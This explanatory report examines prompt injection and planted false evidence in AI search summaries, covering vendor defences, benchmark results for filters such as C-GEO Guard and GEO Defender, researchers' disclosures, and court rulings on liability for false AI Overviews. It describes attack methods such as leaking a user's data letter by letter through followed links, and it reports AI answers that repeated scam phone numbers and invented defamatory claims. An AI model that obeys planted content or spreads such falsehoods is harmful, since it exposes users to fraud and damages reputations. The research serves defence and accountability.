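OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT loads a URL automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact URL. A URL containing a user's email address would probably not have been recorded, so ChatGPT would try another site or show a warning. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites partly because many such sites can redirect visitors elsewhere.

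This check protects the user's data, but OpenAI says it does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy. A phishing page that the crawler had already recorded would pass. That limit may also explain how Permiso got ChatGPT to display a QR code and a tracking image four months after OpenAI described the check, because the images' addresses did not need to contain anything from the conversation.

In the attack on Claude that Willison describes, a site offered a series of links, one for each letter, and Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer by following them. An attacker could publish all those addresses in advance, so checking whether each one was already public might not stop the leak. Anthropic fixed this by preventing the page-fetching tool from following links inside pages it had fetched. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*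 welcomes OpenAI's openness about its own check but notes that some leakage remains possible.

### What Google and OpenAI have measured

Most of these documents describe safeguards without showing how often they work. Google's 2025 post lists classifiers that look for malicious instructions, confirmation before risky actions, and notices about attacks that Gemini has blocked, but does not report how often attacks succeed. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says that Google simulates attacks on its workplace products with and without each defence. Those comparisons would show how much each defence contributes, but Gavish does not publish the results.

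OpenAI's post on Atlas has no success rates either. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives one, 50% in tests of an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. Both companies expect prompt injection to remain a problem. Gavish writes that it is not one you "solve", and OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it.

Google DeepMind measured the effect of training in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). SecurityWeek reports its results for an attack that tries many wordings, drops the failures and refines the promising ones. In an email scenario, training nearly halved the attack's success rate, from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Google has since replaced both models.

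OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, which means the success rate of attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The test attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker.

Tests are more informative when the attacker is strong. OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* argues that weak attacks reveal little about a system's susceptibility. But OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so Astra may resist GPT-Red's attacks better than those of other attackers.

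TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such rates do not measure the chance of a breach in a real product. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of succeeding, about 330 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success.

These figures are weak evidence about search summaries. OpenAI has retired its "Search and Function-Calling" test because recent models had nearly reached the maximum score. Google's published figures for Gemini come from an email scenario. Neither set of results measures whether a model repeats false information that contains no instruction.

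### Why planted evidence is harder to filter

A filter for injected instructions can look for text that tries to change the model's task. Attackers have learned to disguise such text as ordinary business messages, and OpenAI concedes that detecting it then becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation". Detecting planted evidence always involves this problem, because the evidence doesn't try to change the model's task.

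A filter could look for signs of quality, such as named experts, citations, recent dates and fluent prose. Rewarding these signs helps attackers, who can fake all of them, but penalising them harms honest publishers, whose good pages have them too. The age and ownership of a website are harder to fake, but a fraudster who posts on a university's site benefits from both.

OpenAI also tries to limit the damage from attacks that succeed. It looks for places where outside content could lead ChatGPT to take a dangerous action, such as sending private data to a stranger, and blocks the action or asks the user to confirm it first. This does little to protect a traveller who reads a false phone number and dials it, because the call happens outside ChatGPT.

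### Counter-GEO-Bench

Two studies from September 2026 tested defences against optimised web pages. Zheng and colleagues built Counter-GEO-Bench from 1,000 questions in Aggarwal and colleagues' *GEO* benchmark, each with five pages from Google's results. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a false claim and rewrote one page in two ways. The honest version kept the same facts but had a clearer structure and a more authoritative tone. The distorted version had the same improvements in style, but it repeated the false claim at least three times and backed it with support such as invented experts, studies or reviews.

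Automatic checks rejected rewrites that read unnaturally or differed too much from the original, and people removed three faulty cases. This left 247 questions, 37 of them about medicine or health. Software split the pages into chunks of up to 512 tokens and passed the 12 most relevant to Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 or Llama 4 Scout, all models that anyone can download.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored each answer 1 if it stated the false claim outright, 0.5 if it hedged or also included the truth, and 0 if it was correct. The attack success rate is the average score, which was 55.7% with no defence. Of the 741 answers, 239 scored 1 and 347 scored 0.5.

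| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.7% |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | Removes chunks that it classes as harmful | 54.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Removes chunks in categories such as violence or crime | 52.5% |
| NeMo Self-Check (Nvidia) | Withholds answers that the retrieved text does not support | 51.1%, on two models |
| C-GEO Guard (Zheng and colleagues) | Removes chunks that resemble known kinds of distortion | 29.2% |

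The first two products look for harmful material, and their categories don't cover a false claim in a polite article about medicine. NeMo Self-Check compares the answer with the retrieved pages, so a false claim passes if the planted page supports it. It also withheld 98.4% of answers from Llama 4 Scout when there was no attack, so Zheng and colleagues left that model out of the average.

Granite Guardian seemed to make Llama 4 Scout more vulnerable, as the attack did better on 74 questions and worse on 57. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the filter had removed honest text that contradicted the false claim. That could explain some of the 74 cases but not most of them, because the filter removed only 0.61% of about 2,780 chunks, or roughly 17.

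C-GEO Guard is a small model that converts each chunk of text into a list of numbers and compares it with typical examples of eight kinds of distortion, such as fake authority and invented citations. It flagged little honest content: 2.3% of chunks when all the pages were original and 2.2% when one had been honestly optimised. The accuracy of the answers barely changed, rising by an average of 0.2 percentage points across both conditions.

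The guard's results varied when the attack changed. In a test on Qwen 3.5 with pages that GPT-5.5 had rewritten, the guard reduced the attack success rate from 55.7% to 22.1%, but it also reduced accuracy with honestly optimised pages from 86.8% to 82.6%. When Zheng and colleagues wrote new instructions for creating the distorted pages, the guard reduced the attack success rate only from 50.6% to 34.4%, so some of its earlier success probably came from recognising pages made with the original instructions.

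Attackers who knew about C-GEO Guard could change their writing to avoid it, but Zheng and colleagues did not test this. They also tested no commercial products and planted only one page per question, so the benchmark does not show how well the guard would work against several pages that support one another.

### A defence against optimisation without false claims

Li and colleagues studied pages that an attacker has rewritten to win more citations without changing the facts. They took 100 questions, collected ten pages for each, and used seven GEO methods to rewrite one of the ten. Their defence, GEO Defender, learned from 36 cases based on 12 questions and three of the methods. They tested it on 616 cases, using the other 88 questions and all seven methods.

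GEO Defender has two parts. The first reorders the ten pages before the top five go to the model, and is trained to rank original pages above rewritten ones. The second is a set of written guidelines, given to the model with each question, on when to trust, treat cautiously or reject a source. An AI system drafted the guidelines by comparing successful and failed defences.

The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and counted an attack as successful if the answer cited the rewritten page. They also counted citations of the nine unaltered pages and expressed the total as a percentage of the citations of honest pages when there was no attack.

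| Defence | Answers citing the rewritten page | Citations of honest pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Filter for unusual wording | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The wording filter measured how predictable each page was to an older language model. It flagged 2.4% of the rewritten pages (15 of 616) and 4.5% of the honest ones, so it was more likely to flag an honest page than a rewritten one. The warning, like the one in SearchGEO, helped only a little on average. It helped more on GPT-5.5, but citations of honest pages fell to 71.7%, which suggests that the model had become less likely to rely on sources in general.

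GEO Defender kept attack success rates below 8% on every model and had almost no effect on the average quality of answers. Each part also worked alone. On GPT-5.5, reordering the pages reduced the rate from 45.5% to 10.1%, and the guidelines reduced it to 10.4%.

The rewritten pages contained no false claims, so these results do not show that GEO Defender protects anyone from a false telephone number. The experiment also treats every optimised page as an attack. An honest shop that followed ordinary GEO advice could produce the same kind of page, and GEO Defender would probably push it out of the answer. The measure of honest citations would not detect this, since it covers only the nine pages that nobody had rewritten.

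It is also unclear how much of the 50.3% undefended rate came from manipulation, because there is no figure for how often models cited the same page before the rewrite. The rewritten page reached the top five in 345 of the 616 cases (56%), and a page picked at random from ten would do so half the time.

### How false alarms add up

A filter can be accurate on each page and still be wrong about most of the pages it flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 page in 1,000 is planted. The filter catches 95% of planted pages and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. For every 1,000 pages:

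planted pages flagged = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

honest pages flagged = 999 × 0.02 = 19.98

share of flagged pages that are planted = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 19.98) ≈ 4.5%

Only about 1 in 22 flagged pages is actually planted. A stricter filter would catch more planted pages, but they could make up a smaller share of the pages it flags. In a preliminary test of C-GEO Guard, the setting that Zheng and colleagues chose caught 64.6% of distorted chunks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. A stricter setting caught 89.5% but wrongly flagged 10.7%. If 1 chunk in 1,000 were distorted, about 1 in 41 flagged chunks would actually be distorted at the first setting and 1 in 120 at the second.

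The share of flagged pages that are actually planted depends heavily on how common planted pages are among those the filter checks. For a narrow question, such as the phone number of one bank branch, a fraudster might have written half of the retrieved pages. In the invented example, 98% of the pages the filter flagged would then be planted. A company could therefore apply a strict filter to questions that attract fraud and a looser one elsewhere.

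The harm from wrongly flagging an honest page also depends on what the system does with it. If the system drops one honest page out of ten, the reader may lose nothing, because the other nine often contain the same facts. But if only one page mentions a small shop, dropping that page could remove the shop from the answer, and the owner might never learn why. Showing a warning instead would keep the shop visible, though readers may ignore warnings if false alarms are as common as they were with Luo and colleagues' link checker.

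## What platforms accept as their responsibility

A search company also has to decide how much of the problem it is responsible for solving. Its published rules and its replies to people who report attacks best show what it has decided.

### Google's rule against manipulating AI answers

On 15 May 2026 Google expanded the definition of spam in its web search policies to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The earlier definition covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems "into ranking content highly". Schwartz compares the two versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*.

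Google called this a clarification and said it was meant to make clear that the existing policies apply to all of Google Search, including AI answers (PPC Land, 2026). That seems fair for a page with a false airline number, because Google also bans pages that impersonate a business or give fake contact details for its customer support. The new wording matters more for a page that reaches an AI Overview through one of the extra queries the model runs. Such a page might rank poorly for the question the user typed, so under the old definition its author could have argued that it was not spam.

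Google's list of spam practices has no rule on fake brand mentions, although PPC Land also counts one among the policies. The passage it quotes matches Google's advice to site owners, where Google warns only that fake mentions help less than people suppose. An attacker who posts the same claim on several sites, as in SearchGEO's synthetic consensus attacks, could still break the general rule or the rules on fraud and mass-produced pages.

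Google finds violations with automated systems and, when necessary, human reviewers. It can then rank a site lower or remove it from the results. If the owner keeps trying to get around the rules, Google can also bar the site from some search features or remove more of its pages.

These penalties all fall on the publisher. They may protect the next person who asks, but they do not help a traveller who has already rung the number. The traveller can report the site, and Google says it will use such reports to improve its spam detection. It does not promise a reply, a corrected answer, a warning to other people who saw the number or any repayment. Google offers more to site owners. For example, when it penalises a site under its "site reputation" policy, it notifies the owner, who can ask for reconsideration and in some cases go to mediation.

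The publisher may also be the wrong party to penalize. Google acknowledges that site owners are often unaware of spam that visitors have posted. If a fraudster uploads a PDF with a false number to a university's website and Google demotes the university's pages, the demotion hurts the university, but the fraudster can upload the file somewhere else. The rule covers only Google Search, so ChatGPT might still find the PDF.

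Platforms tend to enforce a rule some time after announcing it. Google announced its site reputation policy in March 2024 and began penalising sites by hand that May, but PPC Land reports that it was still developing automated detection in 2025. In May 2025, a year before Google changed the definition, people had already noticed companies getting into AI Overviews by publishing lists that ranked themselves first.

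Google maintains that its filters already work. In a statement to WIRED, quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, it called its anti-spam protections "highly effective at keeping scams out of AI Overviews" and said they show official support numbers "where possible". The quoted statement includes no figures. It could be true and still leave many people exposed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ask Google for a customer-service number 10 million times, that 1% of the answers would give a scammer's number without any filtering, and that the filters stop 98% of those:

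10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2,000

Two thousand answers would still contain a scammer's number.

### How Google and OpenAI answered the reports

Researchers at Permiso found that a web page could put a false security notice into ChatGPT's summary. OpenAI answered Permiso's first report, in April 2026, with "Not Reproducible", according to eWeek. Permiso resubmitted the attack and asked for clarification, and OpenAI then closed the matter as a duplicate. Permiso published its findings on 29 May.

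The second group, the Dark Sourcery researchers, went public in September 2026. Globes reports that Google had ruled misleading AI output "out of scope" for its reward programme, and that OpenAI had called the group's report "not reproducible" because a language model's responses vary from one query to the next. Neither company appears to have given the researchers a further public reply or announced a fix.

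Both replies make more sense given that a reward programme exists to pay outsiders who find security flaws. An engineer has to reproduce the flaw, find its cause, fix it and confirm that the fix worked. When an AI Overview repeats a false number from a forum post, every part of the software may be working as its designers intended. Paying for reports of such cases would also give people a reason to plant a false page, wait for an AI system to repeat it and claim a reward.

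Google's reply therefore reasonably describes its reward programme, but it doesn't settle who at Google should deal with the false numbers. The spam policy bans pages that contain them, and anyone can report those pages through a public form. But the form is for reporting a site, and the researchers were reporting that Google's own answers kept repeating false numbers from many sites. Google needs a way to receive such reports even if it never pays for them.

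OpenAI's reason rests on a fact that the researchers accept. They told reporters that most of their results were statistical and that an attack did not succeed every time they ran the same query, according to NEWSru.co.il. The disagreement is about what OpenAI should do with such a result. If a false number appears in 5% of answers and each run is independent, then:

chance of seeing it at least once in 59 runs = 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

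Software can ask a question 59 times in a few minutes. If OpenAI then changed something and another 59 runs produced no false number, the company would have fairly good evidence that the rate of false numbers had fallen below 5%. It is unclear how many times OpenAI's staff ran the researchers' queries. The planted pages may also have disappeared, or dropped out of the search results, before anyone at OpenAI checked. In that case more runs would not have helped, and the researchers' records would be the best evidence available.

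"Not reproducible" is a weaker answer to Permiso's report. ChatGPT may not always copy the false notice into its summary, but Permiso identified something specific that OpenAI could change, the way the interface displayed links and images from a summarised page. Copilot's behaviour also varied, yet Microsoft reproduced and fixed the flaw that Permiso reported in it.

The Dark Sourcery researchers object that they had given OpenAI documented evidence of active scams. Lasker argues that people have learned to distrust links in emails and text messages, but trust a phone number that an AI system presents as fact with several sources. He told Globes that consumers will "remain completely unprotected" until the technology companies treat this as a security vulnerability.

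"Completely" is too strong, because Google's filters must stop some planted pages and many customers can find the right number in an app or on a card. His underlying complaint is stronger. NEWSru.co.il reports that the researchers' system recorded an attack only when an AI answer gave a false contact detail and relied on a source apparently created to spread it. If the count of 374 brands follows that rule, an AI system gave at least one false answer about each of them, which is much stronger evidence than posts impersonating the brands. But the count doesn't measure how often each false answer appeared.

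Calling the problem a vulnerability might not be the best remedy, though. Reports would go to a security team, which usually repairs software, while the fix may have to come from the people who rank pages or maintain business records. A separate channel for reporting false contact details could get a phone number blocked sooner, without anyone having to decide whether the model has a flaw.

### What impersonated companies and users are asked to do

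The researchers also contacted security teams at some of the companies whose customers were being targeted. According to Globes, which does not name the companies, most replied that nobody had breached their internal systems, so they could not fix the problem and were not responsible for it.

An airline can't edit an AI Overview or delete a post on a university's website, but it knows its own telephone numbers better than anyone else involved. It can publish them on pages that search engines can easily read, look for false ones, and ask the sites to remove them. A bank could also publish a page for every branch, so that a fraudster's post isn't the only page that seems to answer a question about that branch. Both companies have a reason to do this even if they haven't suffered a breach, because their customers lose money.

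Android Authority notes that most AI tools warn users that some of their information may be wrong, and Google's help page for AI Overviews contains such a warning. One critic quoted in Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) describes the disclaimer as tiny, but even a larger one wouldn't help users decide which answers to check, because it would appear with every answer.

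A warning about mistakes also leaves people expecting the wrong danger. They might imagine a phone number with one wrong digit, which would probably reach a disconnected line or a puzzled stranger. But someone who calls a planted number reaches a person who claims to be from the airline and offers to help, so the call seems to confirm that the number was right.

Fraudsters also choose moments when people are least likely to check. NEWSru.co.il explains that the Dark Sourcery posts concentrate on cancelled flights, refunds, blocked bank accounts and money transfers so that users will call at once instead of looking at the company's website. A short note beside the phone number, saying for example that it did not come from the airline's own site, would be more useful to someone in a hurry than a general disclaimer.

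People outside the companies also ask users to check. The Dark Sourcery researchers advise confirming support numbers and payment pages on official websites, according to NEWSru.co.il. Landymore reports that Trevor West, chief executive of Podqi, which tested chatbots' shopping advice, recommends verifying a source before entering card details. This advice is sensible for someone who needs to make a call today, but it is a poor basis for dividing responsibility in general, because each user has to notice the danger separately and the users who most need the advice are the least likely to have read it. eWeek goes further and suggests that people protect themselves by giving up ChatGPT's summaries of web pages altogether.

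### Who should act on a false number

The fraudster is to blame for a planted number, but fraudsters are hard to identify and often work from other countries. The practical dispute is about which of the other parties should have to act.

One argument for holding the search company responsible for an AI summary is that its system writes the answer. In doing so, the system removes the stranger's username that might have made a cautious traveller doubt a number on a forum. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of Acalvio, told Security Boulevard that AI summaries "effectively 'launder' misinformation into authoritative answers". The company also chooses the sources, but this is a weaker argument because it doesn't set AI summaries apart from ordinary search results, which Google also puts in order.

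The search company can also correct the answer for all its users. If Google blocked the number in its AI answers, it would protect everyone who asked Google, however many copies remained online. A university that deletes a PDF removes only one copy, and a careful traveller protects only one person. Google's block would not help people who asked ChatGPT, so each company would have to act or share its list of blocked numbers with the others.

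When a number was planted, the companies can reply that they did not write the falsehood, which is a good reason to treat them more leniently than the fraudster. This defence does not cover a number that the model invented or copied from the wrong line of a page. It is also weaker for Google in the case of the Dark Sourcery posts, because Google hosted some of them. NEWSru.co.il lists YouTube video descriptions, Google Sites and Blogspot among the places where the researchers found the posts. Google owns these services, so it can delete the posts there as well as keep them out of its answers.

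The companies' other defence is that nobody can verify the whole web. That is right about most of what AI summaries contain, but an airline can confirm its own telephone number. Even if each of the 374 brands had 50 official numbers (an invented figure), a complete list would have 18,700 entries. The researchers found tens of thousands of malicious pages, so the true numbers might well be easier to list than the false ones. Google's promise to show official numbers "where possible" implies that it can already do this in some cases.

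Someone would have to keep a list of verified phone numbers up to date, and requiring search companies to show only those numbers would favour established businesses. For a business that isn't on the list, the search company could link to the business's own site, or show the number with its source and a note that nobody has confirmed it.

The search company's responsibility also depends on what it knows. Before anyone complains, it may be unable to tell that a particular number is false. Once it has a documented report, it can check the number with the airline and block it if the airline confirms it is false. It should not block a number based on a report alone, because a rival or a fraudster could report the airline's real number as false.

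Search companies can no longer say they are unaware of the general problem. Android Authority reported that Google was aware of scam numbers in AI Overviews after Alex Rivlin, a business owner trying to reach Royal Caribbean, received one. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, records that victims reported financial losses and unauthorised charges. These reports came more than a year before the Dark Sourcery findings were published.

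The case for making a search company act is strong for the contact details of well-known companies, because it can check a single fact with modest effort and protect everyone who asks. The case is weaker for claims that have no official record, where a duty to respond to specific complaints seems more realistic than a duty to be right before anyone complains.

### Regulators and the spam policy

The OECD entry is AI-generated text, not a ruling, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the database as its own view.

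In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's site reputation policy, which is part of its spam policy, PPC Land reports. The policy targets third-party material that a site publishes mainly to exploit the site's good ranking. One of Google's examples is an educational site with a page of sponsored payday loan reviews. The Commission is investigating under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates how the largest online platforms treat the businesses that depend on them. The investigation concerns how Google ranks such pages and does not directly address whether AI answers are true.

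Google now applies this policy differently in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Elsewhere, a reviewer can penalise the pages. Within the area, Google may instead rank that part of the site separately, on its own merits, and site owners can take disputes to an outside body. Google does not say whether the investigation led to the change.

The difference probably matters little for a false airline number. The ban on fake support contacts has no such exception, and the site reputation policy does not cover ordinary forums and comment sections anywhere. But the investigation points to a drawback of asking Google to police its answers more strictly. To remove planted pages faster, Google would have to demote more pages on less evidence, and some of them would belong to honest publishers who depend on Google for readers.

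## Legal liability for AI summaries

Courts have started to decide who is legally responsible for a false AI summary. Most plaintiffs so far have sued because a summary described them wrongly, and none of their cases is known to involve planted content. But a fraud victim's claim would raise the same central question of whether the summary is the search company's own statement or the company is only passing on what others have published.

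### Why search engines had protection

A search engine lists billions of pages that its operator did not write and cannot check. In 2018 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled that the operator has to act only when somebody reports a specific violation that is obvious at first glance. The judges reasoned that people could not navigate the internet without search engines, and that a general duty to check pages would threaten the engines' existence.

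Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) explains the categories behind this rule. German law distinguishes a direct interferer, who violates someone's rights, from an indirect interferer, who contributes to someone else's violation. German courts have long treated the operator of an ordinary search engine as an indirect interferer. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 goes further and usually protects the operator even after a complaint.

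The case for protecting search companies from liability is weaker when the search engine writes a summary, because the summary can contain a statement that isn't on any page. Suppose someone publishes a page accusing one company of cheating its customers, and the summary attributes the cheating to a different company. The page's author said nothing about the second company, so that company has no legal claim against the author, and nobody is liable unless the search company is.

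### The Munich ruling

Something similar happened to a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines under the name GeraMond. In January 2026, searches for the publisher's online shop, Verlagshaus24, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced two damaging AI Overviews. One began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. Between them, the overviews stated that the business lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanded money from people who had already paid, and often changed its name to avoid recognition. They also advised readers how to respond. The first source they cited was a law firm's warning about another company, which did not mention the publishers.

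On 28 May, in case 26 O 869/26, Munich Regional Court I (2026) held Google liable as a direct interferer. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement, partly because Google's system had evaluated the search results, presented them in its own words and order, and linked the publishers to companies that none of the cited pages connected them to. The court also reasoned that Google had introduced the system and that only Google could influence its algorithms.

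The judges declined to extend the 2018 protection to AI Overviews. They reasoned that an overview may be convenient but is not essential, because people can still find their way around the internet using links. Google can also compare an overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them.

Google argued that users could check the linked pages and knew that they should. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker is generally liable for a false statement even if further research could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to magazine covers, because some people read only the headline. The judges found that the overview made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to check it. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Browsing records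 show that users rarely open a cited page.

Google had also received notice from the publishers' lawyers on 2 February. It replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court left open whether Google has to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice. But it rejected Google's argument that the duty covers only obvious violations. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this duty to investigate complaints may affect search companies more than the finding about authorship.

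Part of the judgment concerns claims that may have come from other people. Google pointed to complaints on review sites, such as customers' reports of paying for subscriptions that were never delivered. The judges replied that reviews by unknown users do not prove a claim, and that Google had adopted the claims as its own by rewording them. This reasoning could matter for planted evidence, where a stranger's post is the source of the falsehood. It is less clear whether the reasoning would cover a telephone number, because a model copies the digits without rewording them.

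The court prohibited eight claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary. Each violation can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for members of Google's management. The court refused to prohibit two others. The judges did not consider one of them, that the publishers worked with a particular debt-collection agency, damaging enough to require Google to prove it. The other did not appear in either overview. The court awarded no damages because the publishers had not asked for any.

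The order is a preliminary injunction, which a court can grant quickly on limited evidence and which may not survive an appeal or a full trial. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google said it would appeal. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports that Google told Reuters the case concerned narrow, specific errors rather than how AI Overviews basically work. No appeal decision appears to have been published by early December 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews*, lists the injunction as in force.

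A second German court has since followed Munich. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (roughly, "Google is liable for AI Mode"; Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor whose name Google's AI Mode had linked to another former professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes. The doctor complained to Google on 28 August 2026, the day a colleague told him about the answer, but Google declined to act. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also failed. On 24 September, the Regional Court in Aachen prohibited the statements. The judges remarked that Google would have learned the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. This is another preliminary order from a court of first instance, so it adds support for the Munich reasoning but does not settle the law.

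### The Berlin ruling

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, decided case 52 O 62/26 eV in favour of the search company. A perfume company had argued that AI Overviews and AI Mode answers infringed its trade marks and broke competition law by listing cheaper imitations of its perfumes. For example, someone who entered the name of a branded perfume and asked for "scent twins" could receive a list of imitations with links to the sellers.

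Under EU trade mark law, the perfume seller first had to show that the search company had "used" the marks. Use requires active conduct, control over how the mark is used, and use in the company's own commercial communication. The judges found that the search company had only created a "new search result format". In their view, a reasonably attentive user understands from the many links that the AI is summarising other people's pages. They also found that the content of an answer depends on what third parties have published and that the search company does not steer it. Advertisements for imitations appeared above some of the overviews, but this did not change the outcome. The competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume seller do not compete, even indirectly.

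The Munich and Berlin rulings are compatible because the courts answered different legal questions. A company could be responsible for a false statement about a publisher, the issue in Munich, without using a perfume brand to promote its own business, the issue in Berlin. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* makes a similar distinction and notes that the Berlin answers seem to have summarised their sources fairly accurately. The perfume company also told the Berlin court that its case was not about a failure to act after a complaint, which was a large part of the Munich dispute.

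The two courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. Both asked whether an ordinary user would think the search company had taken responsibility for the text. The Munich court found that the text was Google's own statement, while the Berlin court found that users see it as a summary of other people's content. They also disagreed about who controls the answer. The Decoder calls the Berlin position shaky because the provider chooses the model, its settings and how answers are structured. That criticism is fair on wording and presentation, but the Berlin court is right that whoever publishes the source pages also affects the answer. A fraudster who plants a telephone number, for example, chooses the digits, although the search company decides how to present them.

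Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability and lists three other rulings:

- In September 2025 a Frankfurt court rejected a claim by plastic surgeons because the overview they complained about was "ultimately not false" when read in full. The judges thought that a false overview could break competition law, as PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit* reports.
- Later that month a Hamburg court applied personality rights, which protect a person's or company's reputation, to a chatbot's fabrication.
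- In May 2026 a higher court in Hamm applied unfair-competition law to a chatbot that a cosmetic clinic ran on its own website.

Vetrugno does not discuss the Berlin ruling, and the clinic in the Hamm case was describing its own doctors, so it seems premature to speak of "convergence". The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, but a decision about a clinic's chatbot might not settle how to treat a search engine.

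### Section 230 and text written by AI

Section 230 prevents American courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. It therefore protects a search engine that shows an extract from somebody's page, but not the page's author. This protection may not extend to an AI summary, which the search company could be partly responsible for creating.

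The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that Section 230 probably does not protect text written by AI. He reasoned that a search result reproduces what somebody else wrote, but a language model composes new sentences, so the company that runs it has helped to create them, even though the model learned from other people's writing. Volokh also proposed that a company should be liable if it fails to take reasonable steps to block a specific false statement after someone reports it. The Munich court considered a similar position but did not have to adopt it.

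Defenders of wider protection reply that search engines have always processed other people's material with software. Jess Miers, a lawyer who writes about internet law, argued in Techdirt in 2023 that generative AI resembles autocomplete and search extracts, which courts had already protected. A model produces nothing until a user asks, and its output comes from information others supplied. If companies lost protection whenever software rearranged that information, they might stop offering useful summaries or refuse to say anything about real people.

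An older case involved a scheme much like the planted telephone number. In *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019), legitimate locksmiths sued Google, Microsoft and Yahoo over fraudulent competitors that appeared in search results and maps with false locations. The search engines had turned information from the fraudsters' websites into pins on a map. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the companies because the underlying information came from the fraudsters and the search engines had processed it in the same neutral way as everyone else's.

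A summary that repeats a planted number might qualify for the same protection, since a third party supplied the false part. The search company's position is weaker if its model invented the number or assigned one airline's number to another, so American law could leave the company more exposed for its own model's mistakes than for repeating a fraudster's lie. A court might still decide that telling a traveller "this is the airline's number" adds more than placing a pin on a map, especially if the summary did not mention that its source was an anonymous post.

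### American cases about AI summaries

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in state court in March 2025 over an AI answer stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026). The attorney general had actually sued other companies. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that a document linked to the claim did not mention Wolf River, and that Google's autocomplete also suggested searching for a Wolf River "lawsuit". The company says customers stopped doing business with it after seeing the claim.

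Google moved the case to federal court, where a judge scheduled a pretrial conference for 23 July 2025, according to Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025). The court does not appear to have ruled on Google's liability since then. The facts closely resemble those in Munich, because a system seems to have attributed one company's legal troubles to another. An American court could also assess a specific financial loss from the lost customers.

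A man is suing Google in federal court in Illinois over an AI Overview that allegedly described him as serving a life sentence for several murders. Google's motion to dismiss was still pending in November 2025, according to Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025). The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is also suing Google over false statements by its AI. In July 2026 Google lost its attempt to end that case early, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that Google is liable. Starbuck settled an earlier case about another chatbot, so it set no precedent.

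*Walters v. OpenAI* did reach a judgment. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong and the journalist had not believed the claim. The judge gave the warnings more weight than the Munich court gave to users' supposed knowledge. The decision would help an AI company less against a fraud victim who believed the answer and lost money because of it.

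### Whether a defrauded user could recover

None of these courts had to decide whether a user can recover money lost through a false answer. Vetrugno, Pfitzer and Grünecker do not address that claim either, writing instead about the people whom summaries describe and how search companies should handle their complaints. Whether a traveller who called a planted number could recover losses must therefore be inferred from older rules, and the answer would vary by country.

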